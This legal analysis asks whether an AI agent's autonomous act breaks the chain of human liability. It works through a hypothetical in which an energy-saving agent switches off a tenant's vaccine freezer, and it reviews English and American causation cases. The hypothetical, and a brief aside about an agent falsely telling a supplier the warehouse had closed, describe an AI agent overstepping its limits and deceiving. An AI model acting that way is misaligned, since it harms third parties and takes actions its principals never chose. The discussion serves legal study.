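# How much autonomy breaks the chain of human responsibility for an AI agent's acts

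## What does it mean for the chain of responsibility to break?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several steps, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. Companies now give agents tasks that employees used to do, and some of those tasks go wrong. When an employee causes damage at work, the injured party can usually sue the employee, the employer or both. If an agent causes the damage, there may be no employee to sue, and the people who built or deployed the agent may each deny responsibility on the grounds that the software took the harmful step.

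Lawyers describe the events that lead from a careless act to an injury as a chain of causation. A later act or event "breaks" the chain when it relieves the first wrongdoer of liability for what followed. Courts have largely not tested whether an AI agent's own decision can break the chain, or how much freedom of action the agent would need. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts.

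### The freezer

A facilities company looks after a warehouse where a tenant keeps vaccines in a freezer. The company gives an AI agent access to the building's meters and power switches and tells it to cut the energy bill. Nobody gives it any instructions about the freezer. The agent finds a circuit that draws a lot of electricity day and night, and switches it off. The circuit powers the freezer, and vaccines worth $400,000 spoil before anybody checks.

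Assume also that no contract settles who bears the loss, though in business one often would. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led panel of lawyers, explained how existing English law applies to harm from AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing losses within an AI supply chain. Without a contract, the tenant must rely mainly on negligence law.

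Nearly the same accident has happened with a human crew in place of the AI agent. In early 2021, a veterans' hospital in Boston lost 1,900 doses of the Moderna vaccine. According to the hospital's director, in Boston 25 News' *VA hospital chief*, a contracted crew accidentally disconnected the freezer while cleaning up after a burst pipe, and the freezer's alarm also failed.

The company could set the agent to work on any of four terms:

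- Propose. The agent sends a list of possible savings with the freezer circuit on it, and an employee goes and turns the switch.
- Approve. The agent asks permission to cut the circuit, an employee clicks "yes", and the agent cuts it.
- Veto. The agent announces that it will cut the circuit at six o'clock unless somebody objects. Nobody does.
- Alone. The agent cuts the circuit without asking, and the company first hears of it from the tenant.

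In each setting, the developer is whoever built the agent, the deployer is whoever puts it to work, and the user is whoever gives it a particular task. In the example, a software firm is the developer, the facilities company is the deployer, and the company's energy manager, who typed the instruction, is the user. One party may fill all three roles. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the facilities company. The term comes from the law of agency, where an agent is a person with their own legal duties. Using it here does not make the software an agent in that legal sense.

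"Developer" may refer to many parties. Whittaker reports that the participants listed in the taskforce's statement include data providers, makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), application developers and hosting suppliers. The agent may also delegate work. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), describes an agent that splits one task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step.

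### Autonomy and its neighbours

In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve its goals with "limited or no human input, control or oversight". Its example is AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go. AlphaGo chose its own moves, although a person had to place the stones on the board. In the propose setting, an employee who turns off whatever the agent lists, without asking what the circuit feeds, does roughly what that person did, carrying out the action but exercising very little control over it.

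The commission's definition concerns an ability. The software in the freezer example has the same ability in every setting, but the company lets it use more of that ability in some settings than in others. If the company argues that the agent was too autonomous for anyone else to answer for its acts, the tenant can reply that the company chose to let it run alone, and that this choice may have been careless.

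Adaptiveness is distinct from autonomy. The Law Commission uses the word for a system's capacity to learn and so to change its outputs over time. Unpredictability is distinct from both, and concerns how well humans can tell in advance what a system will do. A timer that cuts the power at ten every night needs no supervision but is entirely predictable, while an agent that may only make proposals can still make a very strange one. The commission treats reduced predictability as a result of autonomy and adaptiveness. That seems right as a tendency, since fewer people check each step and a system that learns may do things it never did in testing. But autonomy and unpredictability can occur separately, and a defendant will mostly want to rely on the unpredictability.

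The taskforce uses "autonomous" differently from the Law Commission. Its January 2026 consultation draft, summarised in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, calls a technology autonomous if it can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. The draft describes this as an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning in between, and limited control by the user. The freezer agent meets that definition even when it only proposes, whereas under the Law Commission's definition its autonomy in operation grows from the propose setting to the alone setting. This report uses "autonomy" in the Law Commission's sense from here on, because we can ask *how much* autonomy breaks a chain only in that sense.

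### Factual cause and legal cause

English and American courts deal with causation in two steps. They first look for a factual cause, usually by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. In all four settings, without the company's instruction, the agent would not have looked for electricity to save and the vaccines would have stayed cold.

Many other people also pass the but-for test. Without the developer, there would have been no agent. If the electrician had not put the freezer on a switchable circuit, the agent could not have turned it off. In Boston, the burst pipe and the crew pass, as does the failed alarm if a working one would have brought someone in time. The test cannot settle who is liable because so many candidates pass it.

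This first step can be harder than it looks, because in a negligence claim the tenant must show that the company's *breach*, its failure to take the care that the law required in the circumstances, caused the loss. If the tenant says that the company should have told the agent to leave tenants' equipment alone, the court has to ask what the agent would have done with that instruction. With an opaque system, nobody may know.

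HSF Kramer's summary separates two sources of this doubt. The first is missing evidence, which somebody destroyed or never collected, and a court may then make assumptions about what it would have shown. The second is a system too opaque for anyone to settle the question. For the second, the taskforce pointed to English asbestos cases in which claimants could not prove which exposure had made them ill, and the courts accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk. Those were personal injury cases, and the taskforce said only that the principle might extend beyond them. According to Whittaker, the final statement adds that a court may ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, even if that defendant's conduct alone fails the "but for" test.

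Purely human accidents raise the same kind of puzzle. In September 2020, a cleaner at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute switched off the circuit breaker of a laboratory freezer whose alarm was sounding. In its lawsuit, the university put the loss at more than 20 years of cell cultures and other specimens (Insurance Journal, 2023). But according to KERO's *University sues company, claims cleaner destroyed decades of research*, it is unclear whether the alarm was sounding because the temperature had already reached a level that would ruin the samples. If it had, the cleaner's act made no difference to them.

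Still, in the case of the warehouse freezer, the link between instruction and loss is plain enough, and the dispute begins at the second step, legal cause. A legal cause, which American lawyers call a proximate cause, is a factual cause close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability to it. Hong Kong law follows the English common law here, and CLIC's guide *Legal causation* describes this step as an evaluative judgment, often guided by common sense and policy. Two courts could therefore agree on every fact about the warehouse and still disagree about legal cause.

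At this step, the company can argue that the agent's choice was an intervening act, or that the loss was not reasonably foreseeable. The Law Commission anticipates both arguments. An intervening act is a later act or event that cuts the link between an earlier wrong and the harm. To identify one, courts look, roughly, at how independent, unreasonable and unexpected the later event was.

Both arguments are weak in the propose setting, where the company's own employee, doing the company's work, performed the last act before the loss. In the approve setting, an employee still approved the particular step. In the veto setting, nobody objected, which might mean that someone consented or that nobody read the message. When the agent works alone, the last human act is an instruction to save electricity, given perhaps weeks earlier, and no human chose the step that came between it and the warm freezer.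 The company's arguments therefore seem to grow stronger as human control decreases, while the answer to the "but for" question stays the same.

A broken chain is therefore a legal conclusion about the facts. If the company won, its instruction would still be one of the reasons the vaccines spoiled, but the court would have decided that it should not count as a legal cause.

### Causing, paying and deserving blame

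People who ask who is "responsible" for the vaccines may want to know who caused the loss, who must pay for it or be punished, or who deserves blame. The answers often differ, as they did in the Rensselaer case. The cleaner turned off the breaker, but the university sued his employer, Daigle Cleaning Systems, for more than $1 million and did not sue him, as Srakocic (2023) notes in *University sues cleaning service for $1 million*. Gulf News' *$1m suit filed for turning off power to US lab freezer* reports that the university's lawyer complained that the company had failed to train him properly.

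Blame is harder to place. A notice on the freezer door said the unit was beeping because it was under repair and asked people not to move or unplug it. One might blame the cleaner for ignoring the notice, or his employer for sending him in unprepared. One might also question the laboratory's reliance on a paper notice to protect two decades of work. A court can decide the claim for money without deciding which of these views is right.

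The same confusion can arise in the warehouse case. The company may have caused the loss but owe nothing because it took all reasonable care. Or it may owe the full $400,000 without deserving any blame, if the law holds it liable for an employee's wrong or imposes strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness or intent. It may also have to compensate the tenant without having committed an offence, since most crimes require a state of mind such as knowledge or intent.

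The Law Commission uses "liability gaps" for cases in which no person or company is legally liable for what an AI system did. Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine does harm and no human can fairly bear responsibility for it. One kind of gap doesn't prove the other. A ruling that the agent broke the chain would normally end the tenant's negligence claim against the company, but it wouldn't settle whether the energy manager should be ashamed of the instruction.

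### Why nobody can sue the agent

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which includes being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it, and the Law Commission mentions that some temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. AI systems have no legal personality in English law, so the tenant cannot sue the agent and a prosecutor cannot charge it.

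Some American states have written the same position into law. Idaho was first, in 2022. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that the bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, which suggests that compensating people harmed by software was not her main concern. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists North Dakota and Utah as the next two states, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee and identifies human accountability for harm as one of the motives behind such bills.

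Denying personhood to AI removes one conceivable defendant but does not by itself make any human liable. Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law that would deny AI personhood and also confirm that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Whether the chain breaks matters more because an AI agent has no legal personality. When a human stranger's act breaks a chain of causation, the victim can usually claim against the stranger. If the agent's act broke it, the tenant would have nobody new to claim against. If the claims against the developer, the deployer and the user all failed, the tenant or the tenant's insurer would bear the $400,000 loss. Freshfields quotes the taskforce as saying that, where nobody was at fault and no special rule applies, "the risk of harm" generally "lies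 where it falls".

That outcome can also occur without AI, for example when an extraordinary storm intervenes between a person's carelessness and the harm. The Law Commission points out that not every harm gives rise to liability, so a gap does not prove that the law should fill it. Making the agent a legal person would not by itself do much for the tenant. The commission lists filling gaps among the reasons for legal personality, but it also warns that developers might use AI systems as "liability shields" and that it would be difficult to give a system its own funds. If the agent had no funds, the tenant could win a judgment against it and still have no money to replace the vaccines.

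Dogs cannot be sued either, and the law has long dealt with them through their owners. In the proposal that Farrar describes, Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues would sort AI systems in a similar way, by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. Under that scheme, the freezer agent is like a dog with an owner. The tenant knows who the owner is but would find it hard to win the case.

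Lawyers disagree about how serious that difficulty is. The taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. The White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, above all for model developers. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. His worry is compatible with the taskforce's conclusion. English law may well be clear about a tenant who cannot prove that anyone was careless, yet it may give that tenant no compensation.

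## Which human acts have broken the chain in court?

To escape liability for the spoiled vaccines, the facilities company would have to rely on court decisions about people, including stallholders, young prisoners, a heroin user and squatters. Whether those decisions also apply to acts by software is a separate question. Even for human acts, courts have no single rule, and judges who agreed on the result of a case have sometimes given quite different reasons for it.

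### Acts that left the chain intact

In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), most of the judges held Shepherd liable for an injury from a firework he had thrown, although two other people had thrown it after him. Shepherd threw the lighted firework into a covered market in Somerset in 1770, and it landed on a stall. A man named Willis threw it on to protect himself and the goods, and it landed on the stall of a man named Ryal, who did the same. It then hit Scott in the face, exploded and put out one of his eyes. Chief Justice De Grey did not regard Willis and Ryal as free agents, because they had acted to save themselves. Justice Blackstone dissented, mainly over the form of the claim, but he also remarked that the two men could have thrown the firework out into the street.

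Rescuers have more choice than the stallholders had, yet courts usually treat them the same way. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy London street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was injured when one fell on him after he stopped them from reaching people in the road. The van's owners argued that the boy's mischief and the policeman's decision had each broken the chain. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments because someone was likely to startle unattended horses, and a policeman who saw them heading for people could be expected to intervene.

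The court had decided differently in *Cutler v United Dairies* (1933), where a runaway horse ended up in a field and endangered nobody. Its driver called for help, and a bystander who went in to hold the horse was hurt. The bystander lost his claim. There was no emergency, so the court regarded the decision to approach the horse as his own.

Illness can also make an act less than free. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a metal panel hit Thomas Corr on the head at work. Irwin Mitchell's *Suicide After Accident At Work* describes the severe headaches, unsteadiness and trouble sleeping that followed. He became deeply depressed and killed himself six years after the accident. When his widow sued, the employer admitted liability for the accident but not for the suicide. All five judges in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held it liable for the suicide too.

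The employer's best argument was that Corr had meant to kill himself. The judges answered that severe depression was a foreseeable result of the injury and that his widow did not have to show that suicide was foreseeable too. Thompsons' *House of Lords held that death by suicide caused by employers* adds that the judges considered Corr not fully responsible for his actions, though not insane. Ken Oliphant (2008), in a note on *Corr v IBC*, called the act "not sufficiently voluntary". According to i-law's summary of the judgment, the doctrine of intervening acts exists because it would be unfair to make a careless person pay for harm that came from an independent cause. The accident had caused Corr's depression, so it was not an independent cause.

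In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the Home Office, the British interior ministry, lost its argument about seven young offenders in the House of Lords, for reasons that did not involve panic or illness. A party of trainees from a Borstal, a custodial institution for the young, was working on an island in Poole Harbour. Three officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed. Seven trainees escaped in a yacht, collided with another yacht, then boarded and damaged it. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from Borstals before. The court had to assume that the damaged yacht's owners could prove these facts, and it decided only whether those facts could give them a claim.

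The Home Office argued that nobody is responsible for the wrongs of another adult who is neither their servant nor acting on their behalf. Lord Reid replied that the claim rested instead on the officers' own carelessness, which they knew would probably lead to damage of this kind. Their carelessness caused the harm through the trainees' crime.

In Lord Reid's view, a deliberate later act breaks the chain unless it was "something very likely to happen". A mere foreseeable possibility is not enough to keep the chain intact. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, he said, but a win is not the natural and probable result of buying one. If the later act was likely, he did not think it mattered whether it was innocent or criminal.

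Lord Reid cited as authority *Haynes* and an 1889 Scottish case about a showman who had advertised a balloon descent. The balloon came down on a farm, and the crowd broke the fences and trampled the crops. The showman had not invited the crowd into the field or wanted it there, but the judges thought that nothing else could be expected. Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, found it startling that Lord Reid had replaced foreseeability with likelihood on the basis of only these two decisions. The criticism is fair, because the cases show that likelihood was enough for liability but do not show that it was necessary.

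### Acts that broke it

The strongest authority for the facilities company comes from criminal law. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who had asked for something to make him sleep. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note in the Journal of Criminal Law, Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. Bosque injected himself, handed back the empty syringe, then stopped breathing and died.

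Kennedy supplied a drug to Bosque, who decided to inject it and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter in 1997, and he received a five-year sentence, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Regina v Kennedy*. His first appeal failed. His second failed in 2005, when the court held that a supplier could be guilty if he and the user were engaged in "the one activity of administering the drug", in the words of *R v Simon Kennedy* (2005), a summary from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the conviction. It held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies.

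Lord Bingham, who gave the reasons, began from the assumption that people have free will. An informed adult of sound mind decides for himself how to act, so nobody else causes his acts. Lord Bingham borrowed an illustration from the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. If I urge you to do something, I may make you much more likely to do it, but I do not cause you to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

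He also relied on *Causation in the Law*, a book by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Their principle is that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend to exploit the situation the first created, and the two must not be acting together. Hart and Honoré thought this matched the way people ordinarily trace causes. If a forest burns down, we look back past the wind and the dry leaves to the man who lit the fire on purpose, and we generally stop there.

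Most of the exceptions come from the words of the principle:

- An act is not free if someone does it under threat or to escape danger, as Willis and Ryal did. Hart and Honoré also thought that a legal or moral duty to act, like the policeman's, makes the act less than fully voluntary.
- Children and people whose illness impairs their judgment may act deliberately without being responsible enough to break the chain. Corr's death belongs here.
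- An act is not informed if the person is mistaken or deceived about what they are doing. A nurse who gives a patient an injection, unaware that somebody has replaced the medicine with poison, does not relieve the poisoner of responsibility.
- People who act in concert share responsibility, so one of them cannot point to the other's choice as a new cause.

Hart and Honoré dealt separately with people who give others an opportunity to do harm. A man who leaves a neighbour's door unlocked does not make the thief steal, but if it was his job to lock the door, he may have to pay for the theft because he should have prevented it. These cases needed separate treatment because a burglar's act is usually free, deliberate and informed, and would otherwise break the chain.

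In a recent murder case, the courts decided how much a person must know before an act counts as informed. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher of 69, and persuaded him to change his will. One night in October 2015, Farquhar drank strong whisky that Field had given him and died from the combined effect of the whisky and Dalmane, a sedative. The jury found that Field had intended him to die. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that Field's hidden purpose had changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing. The judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

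In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal disagreed with its earlier decision and quashed the conviction. The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because he expected Field to look after him, and he knew he was drinking whisky. In December 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports the court's ruling that a supplier's secret wish for someone to die does not in itself make that person's choice uninformed. Field now faces a retrial, at which the sedative Dalmane may matter more than the whisky. The Court of Appeal observed that if Field gave it to Farquhar secretly, Farquhar neither chose to take it nor knew how dangerous it had made the whisky.

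*Kennedy* is therefore secure in English criminal law, but it is less certain whether it applies to claims for money. Lord Bingham himself warned that causation is not "a single, unvarying concept" that courts can apply mechanically. Some academics doubt that even criminal courts apply it consistently. Cherkassky, for example, compares *Kennedy* with two other prosecutions in which the unlawful act was so trivial that ordinary principles of causation hardly fitted. Courts also have a reason to protect defendants less in claims for money, because someone who pays compensation loses much less than someone who goes to prison for manslaughter.

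In civil cases, a claimant's own unreasonable conduct can break the chain. In *McKew v Holland and Hannan and Cubitts* (1969), an injury at work, for which his employers were liable, had left McKew with a left leg that sometimes gave way without warning. He started down a steep staircase with no handrail, his leg gave way, and he jumped to land on his feet, badly breaking his ankle. Lord Reid held that a man who knows his leg may fail must act "reasonably and carefully". McKew had not, so his employers did not have to pay for the ankle injury.

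Lord Reid thought that an active man with McKew's disability might well take an unreasonable risk. So an act may be quite likely and still break the chain. This seems to conflict with what he wrote about the Borstal trainees a few months later, but the two opinions can be reconciled if likelihood is necessary for liability but not always sufficient.

A court can also reduce the damages when a claimant has been careless, and some critics thought this would have been better in McKew's case. The Court of Appeal took this approach in *Spencer v Wincanton Holdings* (2009). Spencer had lost a leg after an accident at work, and he later fell at a petrol station after getting out of his car without his artificial leg or his sticks. The employer remained liable for the fall, but Spencer's damages for it were reduced by a third.

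The last of the leading English cases concerned damage by squatters. In 1973, workmen replacing a sewer for Camden council broke a water main outside Rosemary Lamb's house in Hampstead. The water washed soil from under the foundations, the walls cracked and the tenant moved out. A year later squatters broke into the empty house. They left, but others followed in 1975, burned the panelling and ripped out the central heating. The council accepted that it had to pay for the subsidence, but refused to pay nearly £30,000 for the squatters' damage.

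The trial judge was inclined to think the squatting was foreseeable but was sure it had not been likely, so Mrs Lamb lost under Lord Reid's test. The Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981) that she should lose, but its three judges disagreed about why.

Lord Denning thought that Lord Reid's test was wrong. An escaped prisoner is very likely to commit burglaries on his way across the country, and the Home Office could not sensibly pay for them all. The test also could not explain *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), in which a decorator who left a house unlocked had to pay for a stolen bracelet, although a theft was never very likely. Lord Denning preferred to treat the question openly as one of policy. In his view, it was Mrs Lamb's job, through her agents, to keep the squatters out, since the council had no right even to enter the house. He added that householders usually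 insure against theft and malicious damage.

Lord Justice Oliver thought Lord Reid's test workable and, if anything, too generous to claimants. He suggested that a court might sometimes require the later act to have been almost inevitable where the defendant has no control over the third party. Lord Justice Watkins thought the damage foreseeable but had an "instinctive feeling" that it was too remote. He would have looked at who did the damage, when, where and with what intention, and who was responsible for preventing it.

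The judges in *Lamb* were so divided that the case is poor authority for any one test, but all three refused to make the council pay for an independent person's crime merely because it was a foreseeable possibility. Lord Denning's question about whose job it was is also useful, despite its casual wording. The council had no power over the squatters, whereas the Borstal officers had the power to control the trainees and orders to do so. In the freezer case, the facilities company seems closer to the officers, because it chose the agent, gave it access to the switches and could have withdrawn that access.

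### The American rule

American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatements do not bind a court until it adopts them. The Second Restatement of Torts (1965) calls an intervening act that ends liability a superseding cause, and its section 442 lists six considerations for identifying one. The first three are whether the intervening act brought about a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's carelessness would otherwise have caused, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, and whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant had created. The other three are whether a third person caused it, whether that person's conduct was wrongful enough to make them liable, and how badly they behaved.

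*Derdiarian v Felix Contracting* (1980) shows how these considerations can conflict. Felix was digging up a street in Mount Vernon, New York, to lay a gas main. Derdiarian, who worked for a subcontractor, was sealing the pipe near a kettle of enamel heated to 400°F. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, and his car went through the single wooden barricade and hit Derdiarian and the kettle. Burning enamel covered Derdiarian, who survived and sued Felix for failing to protect the site properly.

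Felix blamed the driver, and several of the considerations in section 442 supported that argument. The driver was a third person who had intervened, he was seriously at fault, and his seizure had nothing to do with the barricade. But an injury to a worker is the kind of harm to expect when a site is open to traffic. The section assigns no weights to its considerations, so a court could use them to justify either result.

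New York's highest court upheld the verdict against Felix. The company's carelessness had created the risk that a car would enter the site and hurt a worker, which is what happened. Felix did not need to foresee the seizure. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a rental company had supplied a car with a faulty boot lid. Another driver hit the customer while he stood behind the parked car trying to shut the lid. His claim against the rental company failed. The fault explained why he was standing there, but the main danger of a faulty lid is that it will fly open on the road.

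Section 34 of the Third Restatement (2010) made this reasoning the general rule. When an independent act is also a factual cause, the defendant is liable only for harms that result "from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (wrongful under tort law). A court first identifies the dangers that should have led the defendant to act differently, then compares them with what happened. The later actor's guilt no longer counts separately. The Second Restatement already had a similar rule for one situation. Under its section 449, a third person's act does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that act was likely.

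The institute made the change because there is less need to excuse one careless party for another's worse conduct now that most states let juries divide a loss according to fault, as the jury in *Derdiarian* did. Under older American law, juries often could not do this, and treating the worse wrongdoer's act as a superseding cause spared the other from paying for everything.

Section 34 fits most of the English civil cases well. Leaving young offenders unguarded is dangerous because they may escape and damage property, and the Borstal officers' carelessness led to that kind of harm. Breaking a water main is dangerous because it may cause flooding and subsidence, and hardly anyone would name squatters as one of the risks. The result still depends on how broadly a court describes the risk, as it does under the English rules on remoteness.

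It fits *Kennedy* much less well. The main reason not to hand someone a syringe of heroin is that he may inject it and die. If a court applied section 34 to a damages claim on those facts, Bosque's death would clearly fall within that risk. His free choice might reduce or defeat the claim under some other doctrine, but section 34 itself gives it no special weight.

### When foreseeability and voluntariness conflict

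A free and deliberate act does not always break the chain, as the Lords had held eight years before *Kennedy* in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999). The police knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself, but an officer left the flap in his cell door open, and the prisoner used it to hang himself. A doctor had found no sign of mental illness, and the Lords assumed he was of sound mind. They still held the police liable, because the police had accepted that they owed him a duty to take care to prevent suicide, and that duty would be worthless if the suicide itself ended their liability. The Lords halved the damages.

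Bosque and the prisoner both made a choice, and in both cases the danger was obvious to others, but the police had a duty to stop the prisoner from making his choice. The table lists these two cases alongside four others.

| Later act | Free and informed? | Foreseeable? | Defendant's job to prevent it? | Chain broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured employee kills himself | Not fully | The depression was | No | No |
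| Trainees damage a yacht | Yes | Very likely | Yes | No |
| Prisoner hangs himself | Treated as such | Yes, a known risk | Yes | No |
| Adult injects heroin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Injured man risks steep stairs | Yes | Perhaps quite likely | No | Yes |
| Squatters wreck a house | Yes | Perhaps, but not likely | No | Yes |

In these six cases, the chain broke only where a free and informed person did something that the defendant had no particular duty to prevent. Foreseeability alone predicts the results badly. Kennedy foresaw the injection and even warned Bosque that it might kill him, but was still not guilty of manslaughter. Corr's employer had to pay damages even though it probably never thought of suicide.

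Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and the fourth column involves some judgment. For example, an employer's duty to keep its workers safe could be described broadly enough to include McKew's staircase. The heroin case was also a prosecution, whereas the other five were claims for money. Still, the pattern explains why the two sides in the freezer case would emphasise different facts. The company would stress how freely the agent had chosen the circuit. The tenant would do better not to dispute that, and to show instead that anyone who gives an agent control of a building's power has a duty to stop it from cutting off the freezer.

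## Can an AI agent's own decision count as an intervening act?

Courts have decided so few cases about AI that lawyers have to argue by analogy. The facilities company could argue that the agent's decision to cut the freezer's circuit should end the company's liability, just as Bosque's decision to inject himself ended Kennedy's.

They can compare the agent's decision to a free human choice, to a natural event or an animal's movement, or to the working of a tool. The comparison the court accepts determines what the company would have to prove about the freezer.

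### A person, a horse or a timer

Comparing the agent's decision to a free human choice helps the company most, but the decision would have to meet Hart and Honoré's strict conditions. An agent that cuts a circuit labelled only "C14" has no information about vaccines, so it resembles the nurse who injects poison believing it is medicine. It is also carrying out the company's instruction, which makes it hard to present as an outsider.

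The company could try to prove that the agent had information about the vaccines and cut the power anyway. That might help on causation, but the tenant would then ask why the company had given such a system control of the switches. Even a fully informed choice by the agent might not relieve the company of responsibility. The Borstal trainees in *Dorset Yacht* knew what they were doing, and the Home Office still lost because its officers were supposed to control them.

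When wind, rain or an animal contributes to harm, courts ask how extraordinary the event was, not whether the wind or the animal acted freely. If somebody carelessly lights a bonfire and an ordinary wind carries sparks to a neighbour's roof, the wind does not excuse them, though a freak storm might. In *Haynes v Harwood*, the horses bolted with nobody at the reins, and the van's owners still had to pay.

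The company's case looks weak on that question. It told an agent to save electricity and gave it the power to switch off circuits, and the agent switched off one that used a lot of electricity. That is hardly more surprising than horses bolting in a busy street. The company would have a better case if the agent had written to the electricity supplier, falsely claiming that the warehouse had closed, and the supplier had then cut off the whole building. The agent is more like the horse than the storm, because the company could have restrained the agent.

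If the agent is a tool, there is no intervening act. The company itself cut the power, using software as it might have used a timer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's expectation, in its January draft, that AI will in many cases "simply be considered a tool" of whoever exercises relevant control over it. The company would not automatically be liable, because a person who carefully uses a well-tested tool is not negligent when it fails. But it could no longer rely on the agent's choice as a defence, and would have to show that it had taken proper care or that somebody else, such as the developer, was at fault.

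The comparison with a tool works well in the propose setting, where an employee turns the switch. It is less convincing when the agent works alone, because a person who sets a timer chooses which circuit it cuts and when, but nobody at the company picked the freezer's circuit.

The taskforce's draft said that the outputs of foundation models do not fit neatly into the usual categories of intervening act, which are natural events and the acts of other people. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which speaks for injured claimants, agreed in its response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), but warned against creating a new category. It feared that a court might treat an AI system's "learning" of new behaviour as an intervening act, and so leave injured people with nobody to claim against.

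*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce's final statement compared autonomous AI to a child. A child's act does not usually break the chain of responsibility, even if it is deliberate and voluntary, as with the boy who threw the stone in *Haynes*.

The comparison with a child lets a court accept that the agent made some kind of choice without treating it as a responsible adult. It is imperfect because the law excuses children for being immature and knowing little of the world, while the freezer agent may have more information about electrical loads than anyone at the company. A child, unlike the agent, is also a legal person whom the injured party can sometimes sue. But in both cases somebody else decides how much freedom to allow, and that seems a better reason to keep the chain of responsibility intact than any supposed childishness in the software.

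### A reward for using AI

*Legal Causation and AI* (Steel, 2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI and private law, identifies two core problems for the law's causal rules. Opacity makes it difficult to prove what happened, and autonomy means that an AI system might count as an intervening agent. If it did, Steel warns, using AI would have "liability-avoiding effects".

Suppose two companies look after identical warehouses. The first sends a technician to cut the electricity bill, and he carelessly switches off a tenant's freezer full of vaccines. The company must pay, because an employer is normally liable for an employee's careless work. The second company uses an AI agent, which switches off an identical freezer for the same reason. If the agent's decision breaks the chain of causation, the tenant's negligence claim against the second company fails.

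The tenant could not rely on the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a party can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person, which an AI system is not. The second company would therefore want the court to treat the agent as a person when deciding who caused the loss, but not when deciding who must pay for the agent's mistakes.

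If one warehouse in a hundred lost $400,000 of vaccines this way each year, the average annual cost would be $4,000 per warehouse. A company with human technicians would have to budget for that cost, but a company with agents could leave it to its tenants or their insurers, and so save money even if its agents made just as many mistakes.

The incentive could also discourage supervision. In the approve setting, an employee clicks "yes" before the agent cuts the circuit, so the company would find it hard to deny responsibility for that approval. If it removed the employee, it would have a stronger argument that the agent had acted independently. A rule that rewarded this would be perverse, because the employee was the last person who might have asked about the freezer.

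The company could correctly reply that a bad incentive does not prove that its instruction was a factual cause of the loss, but legal cause has always involved policy, as Lord Denning admitted in *Lamb*. A better reply is that incentives matter only where the defendant could have acted differently. They are a strong reason to hold the company responsible for the terms on which it let the agent work, but a weaker reason to hold a distant data supplier responsible for a circuit in a warehouse it has never heard of.

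Steel also sees particular problems with "informational and decisional AI". The propose setting is roughly informational, because the agent supplies a list and an employee acts on it. The alone setting is closer to decisional. In the propose setting, the company must explain the employee's decision, which might itself be careless. In the alone setting, any carelessness must lie in what people decided before the agent started work.

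### What the word "autonomous" leaves out

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks that many people in the debate misleadingly describe AI systems as autonomous, unpredictable and unexplainable, and then conclude that humans have lost control of the risks. As an example of the language she distrusts, she quotes a European Commission working document that assumes that "even with good intentions, AI systems can cause unintentional harm".

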